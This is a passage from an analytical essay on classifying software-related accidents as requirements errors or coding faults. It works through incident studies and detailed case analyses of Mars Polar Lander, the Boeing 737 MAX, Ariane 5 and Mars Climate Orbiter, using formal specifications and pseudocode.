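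So the 40% may include coding faults. It may also leave out some requirements errors, because whether added code could have averted an incident is a matter of opinion. The study concludes that added code could not have averted any of the six incidents that began with a wrong command from an operator. Yet it recommends software safeguards against such commands, such as making operators confirm a command after seeing its consequences. Counting those six incidents as cases of missing code would raise the share from 40% to 51%.

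The judgement about foreseeability is even looser. Prokop calls it highly subjective and concedes that a project with unlimited resources could have foreseen all nine. The nine include cases where engineers had studied the aerodynamics but not fully understood them, and cases of very unusual sensor readings. In the first section's model, most of the nine are false or incomplete domain assumptions. If the judgement is right, better requirements work within an ordinary budget would not have prevented them.

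In slides for a March 2024 workshop, under the same title as the paper, Prokop (2024) kept the 55 incidents and the main shares but stated the conclusion more strongly. Prokop writes that most incidents come from errors in code or logic, "but very few are 'mistakes'". This claim depends on counting only ordinary programming errors as mistakes, and on putting wrong logic, missing requirements and poor models of the physical world in one large group.

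### A list of hazards that engineers foresaw

NASA's April 2026 review, *Reducing Risk in Software-Driven Hazards Across NASA Programs*, starts from hazards instead of accidents. It used generative AI to extract every hazard with a software element from a database covering several programmes, including the Orion spacecraft and the rocket that launches it. It lists the ten most common types, beginning with wrong outputs from flight computers and wrong data from navigation units.

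The list can't be used to compare requirements errors with coding faults, because it gives no percentages and "requirements, design or code defects" is a single entry. Most of the other entries describe what goes wrong, such as a command sent at the wrong time, but not why.

A hazard database can include problems that have not yet caused an accident. But it contains only what engineers have thought of, so it omits unforeseen situations and the missing requirements that go with them. This may help to explain why the 2026 review and Prokop give different advice. The review suggests considering different compilers and operating systems for redundant computers, so that one defect does not disable them all. Prokop had found no incident that began with a compiler or operating system, and thought it more useful to have separate teams write the requirements and tests independently.

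### Cases chosen because something went wrong

The incidents in both collections were chosen because something bad had happened or nearly had. That is the right starting point for estimating *q*, the share of serious failures that come from errors in stated intent, because *q* is a share of failures, not of all faults. But the collections contain only the failures that somebody noticed, investigated and connected to a control system or to software.

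Few incidents get that far. According to Jones, HSE's inspectors collected the cases that came to their attention. About a decade later, Johnson and Bowell reported on interviews at ten companies and organisations that supplied or operated such systems. One company had 750 incidents a year and investigated six in detail, only one of which involved a special investigation of a control system. Operators often struggled to tell whether the control system had played any part. If a coding fault made a valve stick for a moment, people may have blamed the valve, and they could just as easily have mistaken a flaw in the specification for an operator's error. We don't know which type of error goes unrecognised more often, so we can't correct for the difference.

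The incidents that get a full investigation may not be typical. When Bowell and colleagues planned trials of a new classification scheme for HSE, they wanted typical sets of events and decided not to concentrate on large, high-impact ones, because these are visible and organisations handle them specially. NASA's collection includes many high-impact events, with 27 of its 55 incidents ending in a lost vehicle or mission or cutting a mission short.

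Neither collection includes systems that worked, so we can use them to estimate what share of incidents each type of error caused, but not to infer, as people often do, that errors in specifications are more dangerous than errors in code. In the British collection, specification errors caused 15 of the 34 incidents, and errors of design and implementation caused 5. Suppose that the British systems, together with all similar ones that never had an incident, contained 1,500 specification errors and 500 errors of design and implementation. An error of either type would then have had a 1% chance of causing an incident. But the same incidents could have come from 150 specification errors and 5,000 of the other type, in which case a specification error would have been 100 times as dangerous.

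Missing requirements are easy to find in hindsight after any accident, and HSE already had a view on prevention before it counted the incidents. In its 1987 guidelines, HSE told companies to assess hazards first and then set safety requirements. Jones argued from the early incidents that companies had probably not followed this advice, and that if they had, they would have identified a significant number of the causes that arose before operation. This may well be true, but an agency that looks for skipped steps in its own procedure is likely to find them. The booklet's stated purpose is also to raise awareness through cases that "show that obvious defects could have been prevented", and cases chosen for that reason are a poor sample of incidents, though they are useful as lessons.

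Neither HSE's conference papers nor the NASA study reports a test of whether a second group of analysts would have classified the incidents the same way. The NASA material allows one small comparison. The paper marks four incidents as fixable by a restart, but the tables in Prokop's 2024 slides mark only two, differing on the North American power failure of 2003 and the Facebook outage of 2021. Whether a restart would have helped is a fairly concrete question, and probably easier to answer than whether a project should have foreseen a missing requirement.

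## Mars Polar Lander and the Boeing 737 MAX: software that did what was specified

Investigators documented two cases thoroughly enough for us to trace the error from the requirement to the crash. One is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose touchdown software fits on half a page. The other is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where one of the false assumptions was about pilots.

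### The most likely sequence

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It went silent as planned while it turned to enter the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators had to infer the cause. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and appointed a review board, whose findings appear in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board had "little doubt" that the descent engines had shut down too early, though it could not rule out other causes. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists some of the other causes the board found plausible, such as ground too rough for the lander and a loss of control.

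The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the legs swung out into their landing position. This typically made the sensors signal "touchdown" for a few hundredths of a second, and the software recorded the signal. When the radar detected the ground 40 metres below, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It had already recorded one, so it shut the engines down. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

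The impact speed is easy to check. According to JPL, the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and gravity on Mars is three eighths of gravity on Earth, or about 3.68 metres per second squared. Ignoring the thin air, the speed after a fall of 40 metres is

√(13² + 2 × 3.68 × 40) = √463 ≈ 21.5 metres per second.

The JPL report gives the impact speed as 22 metres per second in one place and "approximately 20" in another, and 22 fits the arithmetic better. The fall would have lasted a little over two seconds. The mission web page *Entry, Descent And Landing* describes a planned final descent at a constant speed of around 2.4 metres per second, so the lander hit the ground at about nine times the planned speed.

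The board based its confidence on ground tests. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and needed two touchdown readings in a row. A false signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to produce two readings, and was certain to if it lasted 20. Between those lengths the result depended on timing, so a 12-millisecond signal would produce two readings about one time in five. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Both tests produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, and a false signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines. If Mars Polar Lander was still working when it reached 40 metres, it probably shut down its engines.

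### The requirement in logic

The software requirements for touchdown had four clauses. Clauses (a) and (b) required the software to read the sensors 100 times a second, and to be able to do so whether or not it was yet allowed to signal a landing. The other two, slightly shortened, were:

- (c) On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if it indicates touchdown on two consecutive reads.
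- (d) Signal a landing after two consecutive reads indicating touchdown from any one of the good sensors.

To write these in logic, number the reads 1, 2, 3 and so on from the start of sampling, about 12 minutes before the lander reaches 40 metres. Let *T*(*i*, *n*) mean that the sensor on leg *i* indicates touchdown at read *n*. Let *e* be the last read before the radar detects 40 metres, and let *off*(*n*) mean that the software has shut the engines down by read *n*. Then:

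*bad*(*i*) ⇔ *T*(*i*, *e* − 1) ∧ *T*(*i*, *e*)

*off*(*n*) ⇔ *n* > *e*, and for some leg *i* and some read *m* ≤ *n*: ¬*bad*(*i*) ∧ *T*(*i*, *m* − 1) ∧ *T*(*i*, *m*)

The second line follows clause (d) literally. The clause requires two consecutive reads but does not specify when they must occur, so any pair since the start of sampling satisfies it.

The following program meets this specification. It follows the flowchart in the JPL report, except that it leaves out the handling of input errors.

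```
at the start:
    enabled = false
    for each leg:
        last = false, current = false
        seen = false, healthy = true

every 10 ms, for each leg:
    last = current
    current = sensor reading
    if last and current: seen = true
    if seen and healthy and enabled: shut down engines

when the radar detects 40 m:
    for each leg:
        if last and current: healthy = false
    enabled = true
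```

The proof starts with `seen`, which after every read is true for a leg exactly when that leg has at some point given two touchdown readings in a row. This holds at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it. The variable `healthy` becomes false exactly when the last two readings before the 40-metre mark both indicate touchdown, which is clause (c). The variable `enabled` is true exactly when *n* > *e*. The program therefore shuts the engines down exactly when the formula for *off*(*n*) requires it to.

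Now take a leg whose sensor gives a false signal of 26.5 milliseconds, as in the first vacuum test, and follow it down.

| Moment | Sensor reading | `seen` | `healthy` | `enabled` | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs deploy | no contact | false | true | false | not yet lit |
| First read of the false signal | touchdown | false | true | false | not yet lit |
| Second read, 10 ms later | touchdown | true | true | false | not yet lit |
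| The false signal has ended | no contact | true | true | false | not yet lit |
| Radar detects 40 m, about a minute later | no contact | true | true | true | firing |
| Next read, at most 10 ms later | no contact | true | true | true | shut down |

The program stops the engines because of a sensor reading that is a minute old, even though the sensor is now correctly indicating that the leg is in the air. The health check at 40 metres doesn't prevent this, because it finds nothing wrong with the sensor.

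### Which part of the model failed

In the first section's notation, the program *P* satisfies the specification *S*, so the failure must lie elsewhere. The requirement *R* is that the engines keep firing until a leg touches the ground and then stop within 50 milliseconds. For *S* to imply *R*, three things have to be true of the world:

- *W*₁: the radar detects 40 metres before any leg touches the ground.
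- *W*₂: when a leg touches the ground, its sensor indicates touchdown and continues to do so.
- *W*₃: no sensor indicates touchdown twice in a row while its leg is in the air, unless it is stuck on, in which case clause (c) excludes it.

The argument works under these assumptions. Nothing sets `seen` to true for a good sensor until its leg is on the ground. The second reading then comes at most 20 milliseconds after contact, which leaves 30 milliseconds for the engines to stop.

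But *W*₃ is false, because deploying the legs can produce the pair of readings that it rules out. If we replace *W*₃ with the true statement that a sensor may give a brief false signal when its leg deploys, then *W* and *S* no longer imply *R*, and the table above is a counterexample. We could call this a false assumption or an incomplete specification, depending mostly on which one the engineers could change. They were unlikely to be able to change how the sensors behaved, so the repair belongs in *S*.

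The repaired specification moves one condition:

*off*(*n*) ⇔ for some leg *i* and some read *m* with *e* < *m* ≤ *n*: ¬*bad*(*i*) ∧ *T*(*i*, *m* − 1) ∧ *T*(*i*, *m*)

The old version required only that the software act after the 40-metre mark (*n* > *e*), while the new one requires the pair of readings to be completed after it (*m* > *e*). In the program, the fix is one line, `seen = false`, just before the line that tests `last and current`. Engineers made this correction for the 2001 lander.

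On the same descent, the second read of the false signal still sets `seen` to true, but the first read after the signal ends sets it back to false. At 40 metres, `seen` is false, `healthy` is true and `enabled` becomes true, so the engines keep firing until a leg touches the ground and its sensor gives two touchdown readings, at most 20 milliseconds after contact.

The repaired program still relies on *W*₃, the assumption about the sensors, but only for the last 40 metres, when the legs have been in place for about a minute. The original program needed *W*₃ to hold for the whole 12 minutes of sampling, including the moment when the legs swung out. A false sensor signal during the last 40 metres would still stop the engines and cause the lander to crash.

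### The sentence that did not reach the software

The engineers who wrote the requirements for the whole spacecraft had seen the danger. Their document ruled out any "use of the touchdown sensor data" until the lander had descended to 12 metres, which the project later changed to 40. When engineers turned these system requirements into software requirements, they carried over everything about touchdown except that sentence. JPL suggests that the omission may explain why the programmers saw no need to clear the recorded signal at 40 metres. Because the project derived its tests from the written requirements, the omission also meant that nobody tested whether the software ignored earlier readings.

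Copying the sentence across might not have been enough. A programmer could reasonably have argued that the original program already complied, because it didn't act on the sensor data until 40 metres. Whether it complied depends on whether recording a reading for later counts as "use". The two formulas for *off*(*n*) correspond to the two answers, and anybody writing the sentence in logic would have had to choose between them. The repaired formula is still slightly lenient, because the first pair it accepts can include one reading taken up to 10 milliseconds before the lander reached 40 metres.

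Another sensible requirement contributed to the failure. The system document required sampling to start before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions. Without this rule, the software could have waited until 40 metres to start reading the sensors, and the false signals would have ended by then.

Some people on the project knew about the false signals, which had appeared in a test of a leg on 16 June 1997. On 30 June, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line but did not consider how such a signal would affect it. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. JPL describes the sensors' behaviour as "understood", but also concludes that neither the software designers nor the systems engineers knew about it. The mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in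 time. In JPL's view, a systems engineer who did hear of them might have assumed that the 40-metre rule had already dealt with the problem.

Lutz had found the same kind of failure behind many interface faults on Voyager and Galileo.

### Checks that could have found the gap

Reviewers came close to finding the flaw. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to work out how Mars Polar Lander's landing could fail. Their list included a false trigger from a touchdown sensor. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were left with no concerns. They had asked the right question weeks before the landing, but they accepted a description of the software when they needed a test or a proof.

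Finding the fault by reading the code would have been slow. In *Error Checking*, published in Dr. Dobb's, an engineer turned the flowcharts from the JPL report into pseudocode and invited readers to find the fault. Even with the report's explanation, the engineer needed a long session with pencil and paper to confirm it. JPL recommended using flow diagrams in reviews and requiring the engineer responsible for a piece of hardware to attend reviews of the software that reads it.

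Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that specifications should record why each requirement is there. The 40-metre rule existed to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but the system document mentioned neither. If it had, the person copying the requirements would have had a reason to keep the sentence, and a programmer would have known that old readings were dangerous. Leveson also observes that industry practice often forbids requirements about what software must *not* do. None of the four software clauses prohibits shutting the engines down in the air. A tester who had seen that prohibition in writing would probably have looked for ways to violate it.

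Engineers had another chance to find the fault on 4 June 1998, when they deployed the legs on the real hardware with the touchdown software running. The sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing, so the software detected nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing. After the technicians rewired the sensors and pushed on the feet again, the software detected a touchdown. But nobody repeated the leg deployment, the part of the test that could have revealed the fault. Engineers had also tested the software with a sensor permanently stuck on, and it had correctly ignored that sensor. JPL thinks this gave them some false confidence.

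An engineer eventually exposed the fault by accident during a test run on the 2001 lander. The engineer simulated touchdown too early by pressing a button, noticed the mistake and let go, but the engines still shut down later in the sequence. NASA concluded in *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) that software requirements must include how the hardware really behaves, including false signals, and that engineers should repeat a test after correcting a fault in it.

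Whether a proof would have helped depends on what it covered. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) argues that verification against a software specification would not have found the problem, and that only detailed theoretical analysis or field testing would have. This is right for a proof of *P* against the literal *S*, as the short proof above illustrates. *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* (2020), however, argues that a formal model of the landing legs could have shown the software team how the legs behaved and allowed a tool to detect the conflict automatically.

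The two papers are compatible, since the first is about proving the code and the second is about proving that *W* and *S* imply *R*. But a model of the legs contains only what the modeller puts into it, so the tool would have found no conflict if the modeller had believed that the sensors respond only to the ground.

A more cautious modeller could have assumed nothing about the sensors. The proof would then have failed, and a tool that produces counterexamples could have returned one much like the table above. To make the proof succeed, the modeller would have had to write down an assumption like *W*₃, and the engineer who had watched the leg test in June 1997 could have told them at once that it was false. The main benefit of attempting a proof here could have been that somebody would have had to ask how the sensors behaved, although the proof itself would not have shown this. A practical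 obstacle, according to the 2020 paper, is that many systems engineers have no training in formal methods.

### Was the code at fault after all?

Blackburn, Busser and Nauman of the Software Productivity Consortium found the fault by testing the code against its written requirements, which suggests that the code did not do what was specified. They turned the English clauses, including (c) and (d), into tables, generated tests from the tables and ran them on the actual touchdown code. They report in *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation* (2002) that they identified the error in under 24 hours, without knowing the cause of the loss or looking at the code first.

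Their result depends on how they read clause (c). They took it to mean that the software should mark a sensor as bad if it gave a false signal when its leg deployed. On that reading, the software should have marked the sensor in the table as bad, and a program that acted on its signal contains a coding fault. But the clause requires the check "upon enabling touchdown event generation", which happens at 40 metres, about a minute after the legs deploy. The literal reading fits these words better.

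The other interpretation of the requirement would also have been dangerous. False signals were normal, so the software could have marked all three sensors as bad, and then nothing would have stopped the engines on the ground. In the second vacuum test, one false signal was certain to last for two readings, and with unlucky timing the other two would have as well. Blackburn and colleagues assumed in their model that only one leg at a time would be marked bad, so their tests would not have revealed this problem.

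Their exercise still shows how useful it can be to have a second group make an ambiguous requirement precise. If the programmers and testers had each written clause (c) in logic, they might have discovered before launch that they disagreed about it.

Official and academic accounts also differ on the cause. Spaceflight Now quotes Thomas Young, who led an independent review, as calling the underlying cause "inadequate software design and systems tests". JPL concluded that the software did not behave as intended, whereas Leveson counts the loss among accidents in which the software "performed exactly as the designers intended". JPL and Leveson can both be right if JPL means what the writers of the system requirements intended and Leveson means what the programmers intended. An analyst could therefore record the loss as a missing requirement, a design error or a failure of testing. A missing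 requirement seems best supported, because the software requirements lacked a sentence that the system requirements contained, but it isn't the only defensible choice.

The same investigation found a second software error in the lander that looks much more like a coding fault. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if no command arrived from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the program would finish its countdown only if a command had first arrived through the main receiver. If that receiver had failed during the descent and the lander had survived the landing, the switch would never have happened. The error would not have mattered otherwise. The requirements resembled those of earlier missions, and JPL attributes the error to the design of the software. An attempt to prove that the program always switched after the set time would have failed and revealed the error.

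### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to keep the aircraft handling like its predecessors, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that approved the aircraft.

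An aircraft stalls if its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. When a pilot was flying manually and this angle was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing also changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further and act at lower speeds than in the first design.

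Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes how a failed sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on both flights. MCAS responded to a high reading as its designers had specified, but the reading was false. The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists the aspects of the design that Boeing had to address, and the first two are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

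So far this resembles the lander. Boeing made the obvious repair, which was to compare the two sensors, but *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) points out that "use both sensors" is ambiguous. If the purpose of MCAS is to prevent stalls, it should act when *either* sensor indicates a high angle, because missing a real stall is the greater danger. If its purpose is only to make the aircraft handle in a familiar way, it should act only when *both* do, because a false alarm is worse. Someone has to decide which failure matters more before engineers can choose between these rules.

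Boeing's safety argument also assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, the pilots would notice and correct it. According to the aviation magazine *Flying*, Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training because it expected crews to recognise the problem as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser moves by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected, and that the pilots had been dealing with many alarms and alerts at once. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

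In the model's terms, both accidents involved a false *W*, but an assumption about people is harder to check and repair than one about sensors. Engineers could find out how the lander's sensors behaved by deploying a leg and measuring the signal. Some crews will respond to a moving stabiliser in time and others won't, depending on their training and what else is happening in the cockpit. Testing the assumption means putting many crews in a simulator with realistic alerts and measuring what proportion respond in time. A design change can also make the assumption false after it has been checked. As Boeing gave MCAS more authority, crews had to do more to counteract it.

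Writing down the assumption might have saved the lander, but it was not enough for the 737 MAX. Boeing had explicitly used its assumption about pilots' responses in its safety assessment, and a formal proof could have taken it as a premise and succeeded. Engineers cannot make the assumption true by adding a clause to the specification, but they can train pilots differently or change the software so that safety depends less on a quick response, for example by comparing the sensors. Prokop classifies the crashes as missing code, which fits the absent comparison but leaves out the pilots. The NTSB addressed the pilots' role by asking the FAA for better ways to validate manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond.

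## Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter: accidents that can be counted either way

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Experts agree on almost everything that happened but disagree about what kind of error it was. By contrast, accounts of the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 conflict over what one document contained.

### A number too large for 16 bits

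Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and speed. One was active, and the other was a backup running the same software. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it included a function that Ariane 5 did not need in flight.

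The function aligned the unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that, if someone stopped the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would match.

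The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignited, the bias was too large to convert. The function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

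The failed conversion raised an exception, which is a program's signal that an operation has gone wrong. Each unit's specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The back-up unit shut down first. The active unit had the same failure about 0.05 seconds later and also shut down, sending out diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

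Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow, protected four, and left three unprotected to keep the processor's load under 80%. They believed that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked that assumption against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. That omission was also the main reason nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

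A proof that the code met its specification could have succeeded, because the specification called for a shutdown after any exception and the units did shut down. A separate proof that the conversion never overflows would have needed a premise, roughly

|horizontal bias| ≤ 32,767 for as long as the alignment function runs,

which was true of Ariane 4 and false of Ariane 5. Anybody reusing the proof would have had to check the premise again, using trajectory data that the unit's requirements did not contain.

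### Several labels for one failure

The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system, a finding that supports counting the accident either way. It called the overflow a design error but also noted that the supplier had only followed the specification it was given. Leveson puts the accident among those where the software did what its designers required but the requirements were wrong. Prokop lists it as an ordinary programming error and judges that additional code would not have prevented it. That is hard to reconcile with the board's account, since protecting the fifth variable like the other four would have meant adding code. Changing that answer would raise Prokop's share of incidents with missing code from 40% to 42%.

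The label depends largely on which repair the analyst has in mind. The board discussed all of the following.

| Change that would probably have saved the rocket | Label it suggests |
|---|---|
| Protect the conversion of the horizontal bias | Coding fault |
| Stop the alignment function at lift-off | Requirement left over from Ariane 4 |
| Keep sending best estimates after an exception | Wrong specification |
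| Check the software's limits against Ariane 5's trajectory | False domain assumption |
| Run the real unit through a simulated flight | Inadequate testing |

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected opinions on what caused the disaster. Programmers thought it was clearly a programming error, designers a design error, requirements engineers a requirements error, and so on through testers and project managers. A colleague of Nuseibeh's pointed out that these were all researchers, and that practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame. Nuseibeh considers all these diagnoses valid and adds another, poor risk management. Leaving the variable unprotected was the right decision for Ariane 4, but nobody reviewed that decision when the requirements changed.

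Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, tried to narrow the list to one cause. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he rejected the board's diagnosis and blamed the engineering of the whole system, including how engineers had captured its requirements. A later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, argues more simply that only somebody who knew Ariane 5's design could have known that alignment was useless after lift-off, so the mistake came before any software work, and no other cause came earlier. The next two flights had the function switched off after lift-off and succeeded.

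This shows that switching off the function would have been enough to prevent this overflow. But protecting the conversion would also have prevented it, so the requirements mistake was the earliest cause but not the only one.

### A contract for reused code

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real mistake was reusing software without a precise statement of what it relied on, which they called a "reuse specification error". They thought the conversion routine should have had a precondition, which is a condition that must hold whenever other code calls the routine. It would have required the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. They thought any competent review team would then have checked every call against this requirement, which would probably have prevented the crash. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language with such conditions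 built in.

Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software at Lockheed, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) that the proposed precondition was wrong. Jézéquel and Meyer had written a routine that converts one integer to another, but the real failure occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the software would have failed before it reached their check. The precondition also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted a large negative value that overflows in the same way. Two specialists in specification therefore got a one-line formal specification wrong, even though they wrote it after the accident and knew exactly what had caused the failure.

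Garlington doubted that a correct precondition would have helped much either. The supplier's reviewers did not have the trajectory, and the customer's reviewers had agreed to leave it out. A test of the complete system would have revealed the problem without any contract. Meyer later conceded in an online discussion that once somebody has found a bug, it is easy to think of many methods that could have caught it. Jézéquel said the article was only meant to raise interest in contracts for reused components.

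Ladkin (1998) thought that Jézéquel and Meyer's own argument should have led them to conclude that a requirements error caused the accident. They had ruled out a design error, and if a system consists of requirements, design (including code) and hardware, and the hardware was sound, only the requirements remain. The reasoning is valid, but the board and Prokop would not accept the premise that the design was sound. Ladkin did agree with Jézéquel and Meyer that programmers should write down the data ranges they rely on.

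### Mars Climate Orbiter and a factor of 4.45

Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low on 23 September 1999, and NASA lost it. Navigators had been modeling its trajectory with files from a ground program that calculated the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters. The files were in English units, but the models needed metric ones. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the models underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor.

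Leveson compares three explanations for the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, two of which classify the error differently. NASA's investigation board named the failure to use metric units in the code as the root cause and recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification. The board therefore treated the error as a coding fault. The journalist James Oberg reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that JPL had never specified the units, which would make the error a missing specification.

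The developers wrote in a 2001 conference paper that they had reused software from the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, along with its interface specification, which required metric units. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so they replaced the old thruster equation with one from the manufacturer, in English units. The old equation had included the conversion factor of 4.45, but it was hard to spot among the other terms and had no comment, and nobody noticed that it was missing from the new one.

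If the developers are right about the interface specification, then Oberg was wrong on this point and the program departed from a written specification, which is a coding fault, however understandable. Leveson still counts the orbiter as a case of wrong requirements, apparently because the requirements should have described the calculation, and either they did not or the programmers never consulted them. But if the programmers didn't consult them, the requirements may have been correct. Unlike with Ariane 5, someone could settle most of the disagreement by looking up the units in the interface specification.

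Trying to prove the program correct would have exposed the error if the formal specification tracked units. If the specification's author had copied the manufacturer's equation as plain numbers, the proof would have succeeded despite the error. This is a realistic worry because the developers' acceptance test compared the program's output with hand-calculated figures that contained the same mistake.

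Operations was arguably at fault too. Within about a week of receiving usable files, the navigators could see signs that the figures were too low, but they reported their concerns only informally.

### Leveson's general claim

Leveson writes that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, stem from flawed requirements and misunderstandings of what the software should do. The "hard data" for this claim are Lutz's records from Voyager and Galileo, which describe errors that testers caught on the ground, not accidents.

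The rest of the evidence is Leveson's experience and five spacecraft losses. The five are Ariane 5, the two Mars missions, a Milstar military satellite that its launcher left in a useless orbit in 1999, and SOHO, a solar observatory that lost contact with Earth for four months in 1998. The Milstar launch failed because an engineer entered a wrong constant in a data file. SOHO's operators lost contact partly because somebody rewrote a command procedure without knowing that one of the spacecraft's functions had to be switched back on. Leveson judges that in every case except perhaps Milstar, the software did what its designers required, but the requirements were wrong.

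Five accidents are too few to support "almost all", and the orbiter may not belong among them. Like Lutz's category of requirements errors, the claim also covers programmers' misunderstandings of correct specifications, which proofs could expose. Leveson could therefore be right about nearly all accidents even if *q*, the share of serious failures caused by errors in stated intent, were much lower.

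Leveson also notes that the investigators in several of the accidents blamed the software but never looked closely at how its developers came to make the error. This is a difficulty for everyone who works from accident reports.

### Johnson and Holloway's objection

Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* (2006), accept that bad requirements contribute to accidents but think analysts blame them too readily. Good requirements work helps software serve its purpose, but software can fail to serve its purpose even when the requirements work was good. The faulty reasoning, as they roughly paraphrase it, is that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so somebody must have failed to capture a requirement.

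Their example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine a few minutes after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The crew landed safely on the other engine. An electronic controller had cut off the fuel because both of its redundant channels had failed. In the first channel, the programmers had filled unused memory with binary 1s, some of which had changed to 0s, so the memory failed an integrity check. In the second, solder joints had cracked, probably because the circuit board and its resistors expanded by different amounts when heated.

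The first failure can easily be classed as a requirements error, if the programmers made a wrong assumption about how memory behaves in flight. It could equally be a detailed design error, if the choice of 1s or 0s belongs to that stage. Or it could be a testing error, if the requirements already demanded resistance to such changes and the testers failed to check for it. None of these explanations accounts for the cracked joints or the decision to use the same type of resistor in both channels. About three weeks later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, where inspectors found cracked joints on both channels.

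The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, strengthened the joints and improved the fault warnings, while the operator and the regulator introduced more frequent checks. None of these measures dealt with how engineers write requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be missing a chance to prevent similar failures, or may have decided that perfect requirements are impossible and that it is better to make existing aircraft safe.

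Johnson and Holloway also warn against treating whatever came first as the cause. Requirements come near the start of nearly every project, so an analyst who keeps tracing an accident backwards will usually reach them. Le Lann's argument about Ariane 5 is open to this criticism because it relies on the requirements mistake having come first.

### Testing the hindsight argument

After any accident, an analyst can name a requirement that would have prevented it, even if the cause was a plain coding fault. For Mars Climate Orbiter, the analyst could name a requirement that every equation have a comment stating its units.

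Because it is always possible, finding such a requirement tells us nothing about the type of error. Let *E* be the event that an analyst can name a requirement that would have prevented the accident. Then

P(*E* | error in stated intent) ≈ P(*E* | coding fault) ≈ 1,

and by Bayes' rule, learning that *E* is true leaves the odds between the two types where they were.

The same objection applies to naming a line of code or a test. Leveson points out that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have revealed the error, but usually hard to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. Johnson and Holloway make nearly the same complaint about requirements.

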